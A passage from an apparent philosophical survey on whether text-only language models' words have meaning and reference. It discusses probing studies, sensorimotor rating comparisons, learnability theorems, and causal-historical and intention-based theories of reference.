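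If they are right, Harnad's order of learning can be reversed. His learner starts with a few grounded words and learns the rest by definition, whereas GPT-3 first learned how words relate to one another and then needed grounding for only a few of them. But GPT-3 received the grid and the colours as text, so Harnad could reply that the model had only connected symbols with other symbols.

### Reading a map out of Llama-2

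A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama-2, a family of text-only models, and recorded the list of numbers that each model computed at the end of each name (8,192 numbers in the largest model). Their linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict latitude, and uses a second set of weights to predict longitude. The researchers chose the weights using places whose coordinates they supplied, and tested the probe on other places.

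They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89). For places within New York City, the score was only 0.36.

A probe could score highly even if the model contained no map and recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where the countries are from the coordinates in its training data, then put every city in the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing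 would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country's places in the right direction from the others, but not at the right spot.

Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. If so, the model resembles the reader of the travel counts, who can put the cities in order but cannot tell which end of the line is west.

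Some of the score also comes from spelling. A name that ends in "-ski" is a clue to a place's location even for someone who has never heard of the place. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors only on the short sequences of letters in the names and got an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. For the world, the largest model covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 percent, of the distance between the spelling score and a perfect score. Because many New York names contain boroughs or numbers, spelling alone scored 0.33 there, with a margin of error that includes the model's 0.36. Spelling could therefore explain the model's whole score for New York, but not for the world.

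Spelling gives a model information that the relabelled corpus of zilps and morvs lacked. Tokens are often pieces of words, so a model can learn that places whose names share a piece tend to appear in similar contexts. Gatti et al. (2022) report in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that simple counts of neighbouring words also contain some geographic information.

Even a perfect probe would not prove that the model *uses* the information the probe finds. A researcher could work out where Verona is from the model's internal numbers even if that information affected nothing the model writes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark then did this with individual neurons that track location or date, and they regard the results as strong evidence that the model uses those neurons.

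### How much people smell a flower

Places and colours are a small part of what people know through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,400 English words, from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two large collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete words are, among other qualities. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, head and torso.

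The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. They changed one phrase, asking how much "human beings" experience something instead of how much "you" do, because the original wording kept producing replies that the model had no body.

The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people put the words in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For how pleasant a word is, GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4 reached 0.93. Agreement was much lower for the senses and actions. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which covered only the two OpenAI models, reports GPT-3.5 correlations of 0.27 for vision and 0.38 for the feet and legs. GPT-3.5's median correlation was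 0.64 across the non-sensory dimensions and 0.35 across the sensory and motor ones.

People also disagree with one another, so a fair test compares how well a model agrees with individual people to how well those people agree with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that a model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
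|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model matched people as closely as people match each other on any sensory or motor dimension. The decline persisted after the researchers controlled for the words' concreteness, so difficulty with words for physical things does not fully explain it.

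The decline is less regular than it appears in the table. The researchers also combined all the dimensions of each kind and compared which words the models and people treated as similar. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensory ones, but dropped sharply on the motor dimensions. For the Google models, agreement fell sharply on the sensory dimensions and no further on the motor ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because people write about their movements less often than about what they see, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

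The test also measures knowledge of human habits rather than experience itself. A person who has lost the sense of smell can still say that people enjoy flowers largely by smelling them. Likewise, perfect ratings would show that a model could identify which things people smell, not what they smell like. GPT-3.5's low scores are therefore more surprising than they first appear, because people describe these habits in text all the time.

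### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's far more than GPT-3.5's did. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. If training on images caused the improvement, it should be largest for the dimensions most related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each dimension correlated with vision in the human ratings. The strength of that correlation explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent for Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can usually see the things they can touch.

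*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) concludes that visual input enriches knowledge beyond what language provides. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was later and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the effect of images from other changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performs about as well as GPT-4, though they mention this to show that models still struggle with the senses. If a text-only model can match GPT-4, images are not necessary for GPT-4's level of agreement, even if they helped GPT-4 reach it.

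This does not prove that more text makes up for missing senses. By the time DeepSeek-V3 was trained, the web contained a good deal of text generated by models that had processed images. The human ratings are also public, so a later model may have been trained on some of them. A clean comparison would need two models that differ only in whether their training data include images.

### Taste and smell in lists of numbers

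A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which Wu and colleagues trained models further on part of the Lancaster ratings, which substantially improved the models' ratings of sensory strength. The models may already have had most of the relevant information and only needed to learn how people use the scale. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by working directly with embeddings, as a probe does, rather than prompting the model for answers.

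In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 291 Mandarin speakers on the six senses and five parts of the body. For each dimension, they trained a linear model to predict the ratings from fixed word embeddings built from Chinese web pages and news, and tested it on words left out of its training. Because the embeddings came from text alone and predated the ratings, neither images nor leaked answers can explain the results.

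The average correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. The new human ratings also had an average correlation of 0.62 with an earlier set of Chinese ratings for the words the two sets shared, although the earlier set contained only nouns. People rated "breakfast" 3.6 out of 5 for vision and 4.5 for taste. The formula predicted 3.3 and 3.0, so it correctly linked breakfast with taste but underestimated how strongly.

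Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did something similar with about 34,000 English words and phrases and the Lancaster ratings. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network that used the embeddings reduced it to about 0.016. The network's errors were smallest for taste and smell, the senses on which the Chinese formula did worst.

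The two teams' results conflict largely because they measured accuracy differently. People hardly taste or smell most of the things they have words for, and in the Chinese data over 80 percent of words had ratings below 1 out of 5 for each of these senses. A formula that predicts a low rating for nearly every word makes small errors, so it does well by Gupta and colleagues' measure. A rank correlation measures how well the formula orders the words, such as whether it correctly places "chair" above or below "cloud" for taste, and the embeddings contain little information about that. So the low errors do not show that text contains more information about taste than about sight.

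Gupta and colleagues also tested their network on invented words, such as "crilollering". They showed 281 students these words in sets of seven and asked which three had most to do with hearing, taste and so on. The students' choices correlated with the network's predictions for six of the eleven dimensions, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73) and for hearing (0.69). Invented words have never appeared alongside other words in ordinary use, so the associations must come from their form. As with place names, the spelling of real words carries some information that the surrounding words do not.

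Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask how far one can separate language from sensory experience if language already contains so much of it. The Chinese results suggest that the answer varies by sense. Chen and colleagues point out that people find tastes and smells harder to put into words than sights, which leaves a model fewer written descriptions of them to learn from.

### What comes to mind when people think of justice

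Grounding theorists hold that people understand abstract words like "justice" and "art", which refer to no single thing one can see or touch, through feelings, social situations and remembered scenes. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether language models make the same kinds of associations. They asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity.

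The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor content, emotions and other inner states, social content, and mere verbal association. Models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states. The team then checked whether people and models used each kind for the same words. The best correlation was about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. People answered about the original German words and models about English translations, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

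When the researchers instead had models rate nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. So the models can rate fairly well how emotional or social a word is when asked, but they do not use this information as people do when they say what comes to mind.

A lack of senses alone does not explain the gap. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accept images, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that training on images did not close the gap. Models were moderately closer to people before chat training, so part of the gap comes from training them to be assistants. Differences in what models and people say about "justice" also don't show that the models fail to mean justice, since a lawyer and a child would give different answers too.

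### Learning which expressions mean the same

Experiments can show how much today's models have recovered from text, but not how much an ideal learner could. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the ideal case mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Bender and Koller had argued that nobody could learn what computer programs do from their source code alone, because the code does not state how a computer should interpret it. One reply is that programmers also write tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3" may add a line asserting that x equals 3, and most such assertions are true. Sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" are similar to these assertions in ordinary text.

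Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that has far more information than such sentences provide. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It must label each expression after finitely many questions. A second program then sees the labels and the context, but cannot ask questions, and must say which expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program always succeeds, the learner has recovered this part of the language's meaning.

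Their first theorem is that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Arithmetic is an example, since "2+2" is 4 in any sum. The method is simple:

1. Put all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter ones first.
2. Go through the list and ask whether each string is equal to the target expression.
3. Use the first string that is equal as the label.

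"2+2" and "1+3" both get the label "4", so the second program can identify them as equivalent. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target expression itself. The method would work just as well if someone replaced every digit with an arbitrary squiggle. The learner can identify which expressions are equal without learning that any of them stands for the number four.

The second theorem is about languages in which an expression's value depends on its context, as the value of "x" does in a program and the referent of "she" does in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden limit, M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program sets a number n and then checks whether n is less than M. The learner must work out when this check is equivalent to "True".

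Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. At some point it must stop and choose its labels, and it would choose the same ones whether M is infinite or 1,001. But when n is 2,000, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the labels must fail for one of the two languages. Asking more questions does not help, because there is always a higher limit that fits all the answers so far. No method can therefore succeed for the whole family.

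The proof is sound, but it shows less about language models than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to be right in every context, which no human speaker is. If n can never be more than a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find the limit or rule one out below that number, because each question can halve the range of possibilities. A learner that could see would be in the same position if it only watched a finite number of these programs run. It would do better only if somebody showed it M. The theorem therefore reflects the limits of finite evidence at least as much as the limits of text. Merrill and colleagues adapt the example to English and think a similar result probably holds for natural language, but they have not proved it.

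### Structure without an anchor

Merrill and colleagues point out that if meaning is a matter of identifying things in the world, a system without grounding directly fails to capture it, however well it reproduces relations among expressions. The experiments have a similar limit. Each measures how well a model's arrangement of words fits an arrangement of colours, places or human ratings, and the researchers already knew which word goes with which thing. Abdou and colleagues knew which chips people call "red", and Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the places' coordinates.

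A good fit does not determine what the words stand for, because the same structure can fit more than one thing. A map of Italy and its mirror image contain the same distances. Models trained on the writings of Earth and of Twin Earth would get the same scores on all these tests. We could not tell from even a perfect score whether a model's word "water" refers to H₂O, to XYZ or to neither.

A poor score would not show that the word fails to refer. Putnam could say almost nothing about how elms differ from beeches, yet he referred to elms, and people born blind can talk about red things. The weak results for taste and movement are therefore stronger evidence against a model's understanding of "soup" or "kick" than against its referring to soup or kicking.

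The results show that text contains information about how things look and where they are, which rules out the view that text is only a pattern of marks. But a resemblance between words and things is not enough for reference. If a model's word "Verona" refers to Verona, this may depend less on the word's place on the model's map than on people's earlier use of the name.

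## Whether a model's words refer through the history of human use

If a model's word "Verona" refers to Verona because people have long used the name for that city, the model needs neither senses nor an accurate map for the word to refer. Several philosophers have defended versions of this idea. They start from Kripke's and Putnam's claim that people can refer to things they have never encountered and know hardly anything about, and ask whether anything prevents a language model's words from referring in the same way.

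### Ants in the sand and a message from Luke

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) adapts a thought experiment of Putnam's. At a picnic, ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano. The ants haven't said anything, although someone could read a meaning into their pattern.

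The argument then goes as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano. If it referred to Gödel, his message would be true.
2. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel. So neither experience nor knowledge explains why his word refers to Peano.
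3. The word's history explains it. Luke got the word from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas the ants' pattern has no such history.
4. A model trained on the same article receives the same word with the same history. Its input is therefore not bare strings of symbols, but strings with histories.
5. So a model's lack of experience and knowledge is no reason to deny that its word "Peano" refers to Peano, provided that its use of the word is connected to that history in the right way.

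Mandelkern and Linzen reply to people who say that models receive only the forms of words, and that forms do not determine what words stand for. They accept that forms do not determine reference, but this is equally true of the article Luke read, since nothing about the shapes of the letters connects them with Peano.

The relabelled corpus of zilps and morvs shows what the fourth step adds. Every "zilp" in it replaces a "coffee" that somebody wrote, so one can plausibly treat the corpus as English in cipher, with "zilp" still referring to coffee. Suppose a computer invents a text with the same strings, and nobody has ever used them to talk about anything. A model trained on the invented text would be identical to one trained on the cipher, but its "zilp" would refer to nothing. Externalists already accept a similar conclusion about Twin Earth.

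Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining a man called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano.

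Izzy's case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and presumably has wants. Someone who thinks a speaker must have wants or intentions to refer can agree that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model's words do.

### Does a model belong to the speech community?

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. The phrase "in the right way" in the last step leaves open whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They state this question most directly in the 2023 version of their paper, where they call it central. They think a model appears to belong to such a community, because models converse in ordinary ways, but admit that there may be good reasons to deny it.

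One possible reason to doubt that models belong to a community of speakers is that members must draw certain inferences. A person who can't recognise an elm should still be able to infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that models should be good at such inferences, since they concern relations between words. They leave open whether a member must also intend to follow the community's usage.

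Ordinary conversation is not very strong evidence of membership in the community, though. A machine that printed letters at random could, by an enormous coincidence, print an hour of sensible remarks about Peano, and it would be no more a member than the ants. Unlike this machine's output, the model's output depends on what people have written, so its training must be what connects it with the community. Its fluency is at most a sign that the training has worked.

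The argument also may not need models to be members of a speech community. The name "Peano" in a photocopy of Luke's article refers to Peano, even though the photocopier belongs to no speech community. A model is harder to classify because it writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald hold that models are outside the community but that their words still refer, because their output depends causally on the training text having been intelligible. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly denies that a model's names are links in human chains of communication, but maintains that the model's output can have meaning and be true or false.

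The argument also depends on externalism, which Baggio and Murphy reject in what they call an "internalist rejoinder". If meaning depends only on what is in a speaker's mind, the history of the training text is irrelevant.

### Externalism without its human features

Other philosophers doubt that Kripke's theory, as it stands, applies to machines. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that philosophers have built features of human communication into externalism that have nothing to do with reference as such. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever speak of "crippling anthropocentric biases". They propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means removing the features peculiar to humans from an externalist theory to find a more general pattern that other kinds of creature could also fit.

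Cappelen and Dever's chapter on names uses an imagined AI system, SmartCredit, which assesses borrowers. They ask whom the system's output is about when some of the information in its network is wrong about the person we think it refers to. They give reasons to think that Kripke's theory may not work well here, and turn to the idea of a *mental file*, a store of information about one thing.

In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a version of this idea, in which a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it, even if the information fits something else better. Suppose that SmartCredit has twenty records under the name "A. Schmidt", seventeen from one borrower and three from another with the same name. Nobody fits all twenty, but the file is about the first borrower, because most of it came from her. Similarly, the belief that Peano discovered certain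 axioms of arithmetic fits Dedekind, but it reached people because of what Peano published, so on Evans's view they are still referring to Peano.

A text-only model has no file labelled with a name, but Koch (2025) suggests in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the model's data on which words occur around the name could serve the same function. The name would then refer to the main source of the information that people had when they wrote the training text.

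The danger of anthropocentric abstraction is that if we may drop any condition that machines fail to meet, we are bound to conclude that their words refer. To justify dropping a condition, we have to explain its purpose and show that something in the machine serves it. Koch tries to do this for Kripke's requirement that a person who learns a name intend to keep its reference.

### How training passes on a name

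Koch accepts for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states and so no intentions. He calls Kripke's baptism *reference-fixing*, and the passing of a name from speaker to speaker *reference-transmission*. A text-only model cannot name something by pointing at it, though in principle it could introduce a name by description. For a familiar name such as "Barack Obama", only transmission matters, because people have already fixed its reference.

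Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's reference in order to rule out cases like the aardvark called Napoleon. Koch concludes that transmission requires continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People are free to break with earlier usage, so they maintain continuity by intending to follow it. A model is not free to do this, and its training maintains continuity instead.

Next-token prediction could tie a model's use of a name to the history of human use. When the next word in a passage about Waterloo is "Napoleon", training raises the probability the model assigns to that word there. If the model started treating the name in such passages as an aardvark's, its predictions would get worse and training would push its weights back. The model therefore continues the practice recorded in its training text. Koch acknowledges that this depends on how developers build models,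 and that they could train one to deviate from human usage.

Koch extends the argument to words for kinds. Kripke thought that "gold" and "water" pass from speaker to speaker as names do, so Koch argues that a model can inherit their reference too. He thinks the same is true of social terms such as "money" and "point guard", as long as people introduced them to refer to things of the same type as certain examples. He is concerned only with what the words refer to and takes no firm position on whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

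One might object that training preserves only the pattern of a word's use, which for "water" is the same on Earth and Twin Earth. Koch can reply that the model got its pattern from people on Earth. A child who grows up on Earth also learns to use "water" in a way that would seem correct on Twin Earth, but the child's word still refers to H₂O.

### Green's reply to Koch

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but not his argument. He objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to use words "in just the same way" as their training texts.

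His first objection is that models represent words as lists of numbers based on statistics, and people do not appear to learn words this way. Koch would need to show that they do. His second is that people and models do very different things with words. A person can call a beach ball red on seeing it, but a text-only model cannot see the ball. People also apologise and warn each other, which seems to require a mental life that Koch himself does not credit models with.

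Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant what developers design models to do, not how the models do it. He also points out that a person who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name, and that on Kripke's theory speakers need not be able to recognise what they refer to. Koch has the stronger case. "Just the same way" was too strong, but his argument depends only on the continuity of the practice, and neither of Green's objections shows that training breaks it.

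Green's complaint about scope is fairer. Nobody introduced "if", "every" or "must" by pointing to something and naming it, so a theory about names and kinds does not explain how a model could use these words with their usual meanings. Green therefore proposes a more general account, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as parts of a language with a certain grammar. A person can do this without knowing what the words mean.

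Someone who knows no Swahili vocabulary might say "Mbwa anabweka", aware only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks. If dust settled on a counter in the shape of the same letters, the marks would not be words, because grammar played no part in forming them. Models are demonstrably sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings.

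Koch replies that phatic acts require intentions, and offers a counterexample. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and by chance someone he has no connection with is called that. His command of English grammar does not make him refer to that person. Green might answer that a made-up name does not belong to the speaker's language, so uttering it is not a phatic act with an inherited meaning. But Green then has to explain what makes the model's "Peano" the name that people use for Peano and not just a string that looks like it. The natural answer is that the model got the name from those people, which is Koch's view. Green's account may be better for "if", but for names it seems to need the history it was supposed to replace.

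### Names and words with more than one referent

A word's history of use can lead back to more than one thing. In training text, for example, "Aristotle" can refer to the ancient philosopher or to the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green thinks that a model's uses of the name are ambiguous, and that context often settles which man is meant. The name refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, and probably to the magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. Where context doesn't settle it, there may be no fact about which man is meant, but this sometimes happens with human speakers too.

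Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean a fruit or a bird. They mention research on BERT, which represents each use of a word as a list of numbers. The lists for different senses of an ambiguous word form separate clusters, so a researcher can often tell from the list which sense a particular use has. The neighbouring sentences may also make the sense clear.

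Words such as "that" are harder, because they have no fixed referent to inherit. When a person says "That is beautiful", what "that" refers to depends partly on what they are looking at or pointing to, and a text-only model can do neither. In a conversation, "that" can refer to something already mentioned, but this does not cover every use. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, says much work remains on such expressions. The appeal to history is therefore most convincing for names and for words like "water".

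### Producers and consumers of a name

Grindrod reaches his conclusion differently, by applying two theories of what makes words meaningful. He thinks we should consult such theories because we want to know whether a model uses *words* meaningfully, and he considers it a mistake to begin by asking whether the model has internal states about the world.

The first comes from Evans's later work, published in 1982. Each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing directly, can recognise it, and add new information to the practice. *Consumers* rely on information that originally came from producers when they use the name. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but people who talk about Aristotle still use his name in the full sense.

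Grindrod argues that models are consumers. They have clearly stored much of the information in naming practices, since they can answer questions about Aristotle, rephrase the answers and expand on them. He also mentions *named entity recognition*, the task of identifying what kind of thing each name stands for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, "Barbara" is a person, "the UK" is a place and "the NHS" is an organisation. Researchers got promising results on this task from models as early as GPT-2 and BERT, without training them specifically for it.

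People are consumers of some names and producers of others, whereas a text-only model is only a consumer. This difference explains much of what sceptics find suspicious about models. Harnad is right that a model's words depend on people with senses, but a historian's use of "Aristotle" depends on them too. The difference also fits Bender and Koller's octopus, which could be a consumer of "coconut" even though it couldn't recognise a coconut.

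Evans thought that a speaker must show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which practice is relevant when several people share a name. Grindrod changes Evans's theory by considering a version without this condition. A defender of Evans could therefore accept everything Grindrod says about stored information and still deny that a model takes part in a naming practice.

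### Why people keep using a word

The second theory, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, relies even less on what is in the speaker's mind. She holds that words stay in use because they benefit both speakers and hearers. She calls the effect that keeps a word or grammatical form in use its *stabilizing function*. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. If they never did this, people would stop listening to them, and then stop making them.

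Millikan adds that a sign must perform its function by corresponding to how things are. Having a function is not enough to make something meaningful, since a heart has one too. Her example is the honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. A particular dance or sentence that fails still has its function, because the function comes from the history of its kind.

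On this view, a word is meaningful if it belongs to such a lineage, whatever its producer was thinking. More exactly, Grindrod says that the word's stabilizing function must help explain why it appeared on that occasion. It doesn't help explain the ants' pattern, which is a coincidence. But a language model produces "coffee" because of where people used "coffee", and they used it there because the word served a purpose for them.

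Grindrod wants to deny that the words of a bi-gram model refer. Such a model chooses each word based only on the one before it, and he thinks its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use a word. But the difference between it and larger language models seems to be one of degree. If a bi-gram model writes "coffee" after "black", it does so because people often write "black coffee", and they often write this because it gets them what they want. The word's usefulness is still part of the explanation, though a smaller part. Anyone who relies on the history of use should either accept that the bi-gram model's words refer or say how much of the explanation the word's usefulness must supply. Accepting that they refer is less strange than it sounds, because it doesn't imply that the model understands anything or can tell anyone something worth knowing.

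### Oxygen in the history of "water"

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against an assumption all these accounts share, that a word's history leads to one thing. He criticizes what he calls *naïve externalism*, the view that a word's causal history alone determines what it refers to. He admits that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism about models depends on it.

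His argument uses a theory of explanation on which "Why did this happen?" is always short for "Why did this happen instead of that?" To answer, we have to find a relevant difference between the two cases. Suppose John has paresis, which occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan do not. Only one in ten people with untreated syphilis gets paresis, so syphilis does not make it inevitable. But if John had untreated syphilis and his friends didn't, that difference explains why he has paresis and they do not.

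Naïve externalism has a good explanation of why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since the history of the word on Earth contains H₂O and no XYZ. But that history does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to *oxygen*. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was present whenever people used the word in the presence of water.

Ostertag considers several repairs:

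1. *The use of "water" traces back to H₂O.* It traces back to oxygen too. Adding that the chain ends in a baptism does not help, because oxygen was also present at the baptism.
2. *Speakers defer to their community.* This may explain an individual's use of the word, but not the use of the whole community, which cannot defer to itself.
3. *Speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H₂O.* Chemists who are in the presence of H₂O are also in the presence of oxygen.
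4. *Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O.* This does separate the two substances, because chemists do not reserve the word for pure oxygen. But it is false, since a chemist who asks for a glass of water gets something impure.
5. *Chemists use "water" in this strict way when they are talking science.* Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to some of the chemists' uses and not others, and a theory that does without beliefs and abilities cannot explain how they manage this.

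The last repair also faces a problem about how chemists use the word "water", which Ostertag takes from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. A chemist who asks for water for a warm bath, to keep a reaction at the right temperature, will accept a liquid with an ordinary mixture of isotopes. A chemist who asks for water in an isotope-sensitive experiment means something stricter. So even at work, chemists do not use "water" for exactly one chemical kind.

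Someone could reject the theory of explanation instead. A correct answer to why "water" refers to H₂O need not settle every possible contrast. Ostertag replies that he does not need the general theory. He argues that once everyone knows the word's history also leads back to oxygen, "because it leads back to H₂O" no longer sounds like an explanation.

### Whether the oxygen problem is special to models

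The objection applies equally to Luke, Putnam, a chemist and a language model, because it does not depend on who or what is using the word. It also applies to names. Every event in the history of "Peano" that involved Peano also involved his head, so history in this thin sense does not explain why the name refers to the man and not to his head. Philosophers call the general difficulty the *qua* problem, and every causal theory of reference faces it. *Qua* is Latin for "as", and the problem concerns whether people were naming the thing in front of them as a man, for example, or as a head.

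Neither Kripke nor Putnam was a naïve externalist. Kripke's speakers introduce "gold" for a *substance*, and Putnam's use "water" for a *liquid*, which oxygen is not at ordinary temperatures. Long ago, people who knew nothing about oxygen called the stuff in lakes "water" and would not have called dry air "water", although air contains oxygen. Their usage distinguished water from oxygen, and nobody needs chemistry to find that difference.

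This answer relies on people's ability to tell things apart, which naïve externalism leaves out. But Mandelkern and Linzen deny only that each *user* of a word needs such abilities. They say reference depends on links between a word's referent and a speech community's use of the word, and a community's use includes what its members will and won't apply the word to. Ostertag has shown that a bare list of the things present in a word's history is not enough to fix its reference, but not that a fuller history, which includes people's abilities, would also fall short.

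In Koch's terms, the oxygen problem is about how people first fix a word's reference, whereas models depend on the transmission of that reference. If someone asks why a *model's* word "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, we can say that the model got the word from people, who use it to refer to H₂O and not to oxygen. That answer identifies a difference between the two substances, and it is also the right answer about a child who has just learned the word.

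Ostertag's more serious challenge is about transmission. He points out that Kripke's chain depends on speakers' intentions to keep a word's reference, as well as on causal links. He accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to earlier usage, but he doubts that either is true.

### Why these models are not counterexamples

The argument against referential theories relies on the premise that text-only models received only relations among tokens. But if the tokens had referents when people wrote them, and training passes the reference on, the model's words have referents too. Fluent text-only models would then not be examples of meaning without reference.

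Kripke's and Putnam's theories imply that if something joins the chain of use linking words to their referents, its words refer even if it has never perceived anything. The theories therefore allow a text-only model's words to refer, though neither philosopher predicted that a machine could become fluent by reading.

A model trained on ordinary human writing could not count against a referential theory merely by being fluent. To be a counterexample, a model would have to resemble the imagined community that talks meaningfully about elms although nobody in it has ever had any connection with them.

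This reply does not help theories on which speakers need acquaintance or senses. It also fails if models cannot have intentions and every new user of a word must intend to keep its reference.

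## Whether reference requires a speaker's intention

Kripke held that people who learn a name must intend to keep its reference, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply this kind of condition to expressions in general. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. It follows that a model's sentences mean nothing and its words refer to nothing, whatever the history of those words.

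### A bat in the window

A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two nouns spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, and the sentence makes sense with either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that Sita's intention determines which one she has used.

In one version of the story, she sees something in the window, takes it for an animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners assume she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her listeners' interpretation does not determine what she said, even though it is the more reasonable one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception for someone who merely passes on a remark. If Sita overhears the sentence and reports that someone said a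 bat is stuck in the window, the first speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in Sita's report.

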